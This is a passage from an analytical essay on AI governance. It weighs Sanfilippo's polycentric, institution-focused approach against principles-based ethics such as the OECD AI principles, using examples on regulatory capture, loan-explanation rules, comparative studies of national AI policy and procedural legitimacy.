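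The comparison with a constitution is the useful part of this reply. Federations also have many centres, but they assign powers explicitly and have courts to settle disputes about them. For the scam advertisements, a law could make the platform answerable to the victim and leave it to recover the cost from the advertising service or the model developer. This does not require counting the AI system as an actor, and doing so might give the companies another party to blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, so it does not deal with gaps between those countries and others.

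Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to control, is one of Chilson and Rinehart's reasons for caution about mandates. The worry extends beyond government, because companies can also fund a standards body or host the user group that is supposed to criticise them. Defenders of polycentric governance can answer that a company would have to capture many centres instead of one. Whether this helps depends on how the centres fit together. Suppose that a company has the same chance *p* of capturing each of *n* centres, and that its success with one does not affect its chance with the others. Then

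chance of capturing every centre = pⁿ

chance of capturing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company has an even chance of capturing each of three centres, it captures all three 12.5 percent of the time and at least one 87.5 percent of the time. Extra centres protect the public when the company must win approval from all of them, such as a regulator, a hospital board and a patients' group. But they make things worse if the company can choose which of three certifiers to use, since it then needs only one friendly certifier. The calculation also overstates the protection polycentric governance offers, because it treats the centres as independent. When the same few companies fund or supply all the centres, capturing one makes it easier to capture the next.

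The premise about context is harder to defend for severe risks. Places can reasonably differ on whether a chatbot may use a student's marks, but not on whether a model may help someone build a biological weapon. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe proposals to test and certify AI systems before release, as is done for nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines. They think such schemes are valuable for some risks, but doubt that regulators can specify in advance all the risks of systems that adapt.

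Polycentric governance can accommodate a single binding minimum, with stricter or more specific rules above it. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren accepted in 1961 that some conflicts between authorities call for a central decision. But this concedes a good deal to central control, because if one country's lax rules can expose everyone to a dangerous model, the minimum has to bind every country with a developer capable of building one. Sanfilippo's premises also provide no test for deciding which risks the minimum should cover. A reasonable test would be whether one authority's failure harms people far outside its territory.

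The last objection is that the evidence behind this tradition came largely from bounded communities whose members could talk to and watch one another. Garrido-Merchán lists clear boundaries as the first of Ostrom's design principles, but he also says that developers train the leading models on the writing and images of much of humanity. It is hard to see who the members of that community would be. He proposes building boundaries where none exist. In a data trust, for example, people pool their data under a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interests.

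Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, avoids the problem by applying Ostrom's principles inside companies that use AI agents, where the boundary is clear. He treats the principles as ways of changing the payoffs so that people and AI agents serve the organisation's goals rather than their own narrower ones. This fits Ostrom's evidence better, but it improves how a company governs itself without giving outsiders a voice.

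A trust or a cooperative is closer to what Sanfilippo needs, but it still covers only the people who join. For everyone else, her argument depends less on the success of the fishers and irrigators Ostrom studied than on the failings of the alternatives and on public authority to act for people with no organisation of their own.

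## How her approach differs from ethics by principles

Principles-based AI ethics sets out general values, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, to guide the people who build and use AI. A well-known example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. It was adopted by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, after preparatory work by more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and elsewhere. The member countries revised it in 2023 and 2024. Its five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They are not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that sign up to do their best to follow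 them.

While a principle states a value that AI should respect, Sanfilippo uses institutional analysis to examine who must do what and under which conditions, what sanction they face if they don't, and who set these requirements.

### One principle written three ways

Under the OECD's transparency principle, "AI actors" (everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system) should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". This includes telling people when they are dealing with AI, explaining its outputs in plain language "where feasible and useful", and giving people harmed by a decision enough information to challenge it. The principle is more than a bare value, and the institutional grammar would class it as a norm if "should" counts as a weak "must".

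It still leaves a great deal open. The sentences below are invented for illustration, and concern banks that use AI to assess loan applications.

| Type | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Banks tell applicants the main reasons why an AI system turned them down, within 14 days of a request. |
| Norm | Banks must tell applicants the main reasons why an AI system turned them down, within 14 days of a request. |
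| Rule | Banks must tell applicants the main reasons why an AI system turned them down, within 14 days of a request, or else the financial regulator will fine them. |

The strategy, the norm and the rule all fit the OECD's principle, but each involves choices that the principle does not settle or assign to anyone. Even the strategy specifies that the bank gives the explanation rather than the company that built the model, that applicants have to ask for it, and that they receive reasons rather than a list of data sources. The norm adds that a bank is wrong to stay silent. For the rule, someone also had to pick a regulator, give it the power to fine banks and make it responsible for checking on them.

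Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, which compares AI rules across countries, shows that governments have chosen different requirements. Some require watermarks on AI output, some require companies to disclose information, and some give users a right to request it. Even governments with the same kind of requirement differ in the details. If proper use depends on context, as Sanfilippo argues, some of this variety is welcome. The OECD's phrase "appropriate to the context" allows for it but does not specify who judges what is appropriate.

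Principles can also conflict. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports that critics fault declarations for not resolving tensions such as that between transparency and privacy. A bank might be unable to fully explain why it refused an applicant without revealing how other customers with similar records behaved. The OECD says its principles are "complementary and should be considered as a whole", which gives the bank no order of priority. A rule could settle the matter by requiring the bank to give reasons that refer only to the applicant's own record.

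*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* also finds little evidence that such declarations have changed how companies design AI, and notes that commercial firms may have no motive to follow voluntary guidelines. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in a working paper that repeated, urgent declarations without enforcement gradually lose credibility. He also complains that there are too many advisory bodies and no hierarchy to coordinate them, so his argument counts against a loosely coordinated polycentric system as well as against lists of principles.

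### Who writes the principles

In the conference poster *Mapping geographical biases of AI principles*, Jung and Sanfilippo (2022) made an early attempt to find out who was declaring these values. They collected 94 sets of AI principles from earlier researchers' datasets. Institutions in only 25 of the world's 193 countries had declared their own principles. North America, Europe and East Asia produced 84 of the 94 sets (89.36 percent).

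Jung and Sanfilippo write that this geographical bias "implies biases of coded values". The count alone cannot establish that, because where a value was first written down does not determine whether it is a good one, and people elsewhere may hold it too. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) records that 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in November 2021. The recommendation covers privacy, transparency, accountability and fairness, much like the OECD's list. A country can adopt a text it had little part in shaping, so this doesn't prove that every country had an equal say. But to show that the values themselves are skewed, a researcher would have to compare what the declarations contain and look for values that appear in African or Latin American texts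 but not in the others.

The count is better evidence about who gets to decide. No African country belongs to the OECD, although non-members can adhere to its recommendation. Nigerians might agree that AI should be transparent and still want to choose for themselves what that requires of a bank in Lagos. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that the spread of AI often worsens power imbalances between Western countries and the "Global Majority", by which they mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania.

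### National plans and laws

Sanfilippo later took part in a study by Silva, Kilhoffer and colleagues (2025), *Critically Comparing Global AI Regulations*, which examined policy documents from 64 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The researchers report similarities across nations, regulatory capture by industry in North and South America, and "decolonial dissent" in Africa against an emerging global consensus.

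The most detailed figures come from a student abstract by Silva, the paper's first author. *Decoding Global AI Governance* (Silva, 2024) describes 1,065 documents covering the same 64 countries and two unions. Silva coded statements with the institutional grammar, using the framework that combines knowledge commons with contextual integrity, and scored the texts for "tentativeness", or uncertainty about enforcement.

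| | National AI plans | Binding laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 71% | 39% |
| Norms | 26% | 47% |
| Rules | 3% | 14% |
| Tentativeness | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The laws and bills contain a much larger share of statements with sanctions, yet they also score as more tentative. This is possible because the grammar records whether a statement has a sanction, while tentativeness concerns how cautious the wording is. For example, the invented sentence "The authority may fine a supplier that fails to take reasonable steps" contains a sanction, but "may" and "reasonable" leave much to the authority's judgement. Another invented sentence, "Our country will lead the world in trustworthy AI by 2030", is not tentative at all, though it contains no sanction.

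Silva concludes from the scores that laws define enforcement less clearly than national plans do. This is hard to accept because 97 percent of the statements in the plans have no sanction, so the plans contain hardly any enforcement to define. Silva does not explain how the score works. If it treats "may" as a hedge, it will count a regulator's legal power to punish as uncertainty.

The 14 percent figure is also uncertain. A law often lists duties in one chapter and the penalty for breaching any of them in another, so counting the sentences that state a sanction can understate how much a regulator can enforce. Silva does not report how many documents the coders coded or how often they agreed.

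The broad contrast between plans and laws is still plausible, and a list of shared values would miss it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) warns that people use "AI regulation" for both binding law and voluntary guidance, which can make the public feel safer than it is. The United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" imposed no binding requirements, whereas the EU's AI Act provides for financial penalties. Silva's coding goes further than this division by showing how much of each kind of text tells people what they must do.

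### Capture and European influence

Showing regulatory capture requires evidence that companies changed the rules in their own favour, such as lobbying records or successive drafts of a bill. Silva's abstract contains no such evidence. It lists industry influence among its starting assumptions and leaves the comparison of policies with industry texts to future work. A policy that suits companies might also reflect a government's own belief that light regulation brings growth. The claim about the Americas is therefore a hypothesis worth testing.

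Silva has more to say about European influence, which the abstract infers partly from similar wording. A computer turned each document into a list of numbers, for instance by counting how often it uses each word and giving rare words more weight. The similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, is then

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. Two documents that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, or 100 percent. The EU scored 87 percent with the African Union, 85 percent with both Nigeria and Kenya, 88 percent with Singapore and 81 percent with the United States.

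Swapping *a* and *b* leaves the score unchanged, so we can't use it to tell who copied whom. China and Japan also scored 85 percent with each other, and 11 of the 13 scores that Silva reports lie between 81 and 88 percent. Only three of the 13 pairs leave out the EU, which is too few to show that resemblance to the EU is unusual. Official documents on the same subject are likely to share a lot of vocabulary even without copying. They may also share a source. The OECD notes that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system.

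The study covered only official documents in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean documents were presumably English versions, whose translators may have chosen standard international terms. African policies written only in French or Arabic would not appear.

Specific borrowings and their timing are better evidence of European influence. Silva says many countries adopted provisions of the AI Act before the EU had formally passed it. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* reports an International Bar Association analysis that found Latin American countries looking to the EU's risk-based regulation of AI. For Africa, the civic technology group Pollicy (2025) points to the "Brussels Effect", in which EU regulations become global standards that influence governments and companies elsewhere. Together, this evidence makes EU influence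 likely, but not influence as large as the similarity scores might suggest. It is also compatible with capture, since a government can borrow the EU's risk categories and then weaken the duties attached to them.

The claim of African dissent is harder to reconcile with the rest, because the African Union, Nigeria and Kenya are among the closest matches to the EU in Silva's own scores. The scores do not rule out dissent, since a document can criticise European rules in European vocabulary. But Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, argues that the African Union's AI plan and national initiatives translate foreign models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing. If Effoduh is right, African critics of the global consensus have had limited success in changing official policy.

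Some of the texts behind the comparison have since changed. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. The EU has also amended the AI Act, postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A country that copied the original timetable may now have earlier deadlines than the EU.

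### Why institutions still need a standard

Defenders of principles can reply that vague declarations often come before precise rules. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), argues that non-binding principles have considerable influence and are likely to shape later regulation. For example, the OECD's definition has spread into law. The OECD (2026) has also followed its revised principles with guidance on due diligence for responsible AI. Even Floridi treats non-binding norms that advance towards binding ones as a separate case.

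Principles also provide a reason to prefer one rule to another, which the institutional grammar does not. The grammar can describe a cartel's rules as well as a hospital's. It can establish that a bank must explain a refusal within 14 days, but we want such a rule because people deserve an explanation of decisions that affect their lives. That reason also helps a regulator decide how to apply the rule to cases its drafters did not foresee.

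Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg concede that the GKC framework, like Ostrom's, has no standard of its own for judging outcomes. In most studies, researchers have asked whether a community achieves its own goals, and Sanfilippo and her co-authors recognise that those goals may conflict with society's interests. Nissenbaum's appeal to wider moral values partly supplies the missing standard, so the combined framework already relies on principles.

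Their own partial answer is procedural legitimacy, which concerns whether the people a rule affects can accept the way it was made. They look for it at three points:

- whether the community's members see its ways of making rules as legitimate;
- whether its practices adequately account for the interests of outsiders whom they affect;
- whether the outside laws and norms that bind the community respond adequately to its members' interests.

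Earlier studies of knowledge commons had mostly considered only the members. The authors think that attention to process may be the only practical approach when contexts overlap or people disagree about values. Jung and Sanfilippo's count is evidence about outsiders, since AI affects many countries whose institutions had declared no principles.

A fair process can still produce a harmful rule. Suppose an association of patients with a hereditary disease votes, after a full and informed discussion, to publish its members' genomes to speed up research. The members regard the vote as legitimate. Their relatives, who share much of the same DNA, had no part in the vote, so asking about outsiders reveals a real defect. The association then invites the relatives, listens to their objections, and votes the same way. The law permits publication, and the parliament that passed it had consulted patient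 groups. Insurers later use the genomes to charge the relatives more.

Whether the association passes depends on what "adequately" means. If a fair hearing was enough, the association passes at all three points, even though the relatives suffer. If a fair hearing was not enough, the reason must be that nobody may impose this kind of harm on others without their agreement, which is a principle about outcomes. Sanfilippo and her co-authors could answer that a good process lets people correct their mistakes. That is a real advantage when a rule is easy to reverse, but changing the association's policy would not recall genomes that strangers have already copied.

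Principles alone would not have settled the case either. The OECD's list includes both privacy and benefits to people, so each side could have cited one of them. Someone still had to weigh the research against the risk to the relatives, and it matters whether the relatives had a say. It therefore makes sense to use principles to set limits that no vote may cross, and a legitimate process to choose among the remaining rules. Sanfilippo's policy work fits this approach. The comment she co-wrote for the US government in 2023 asked for federal rules against discrimination, which a local community could not vote to set aside.
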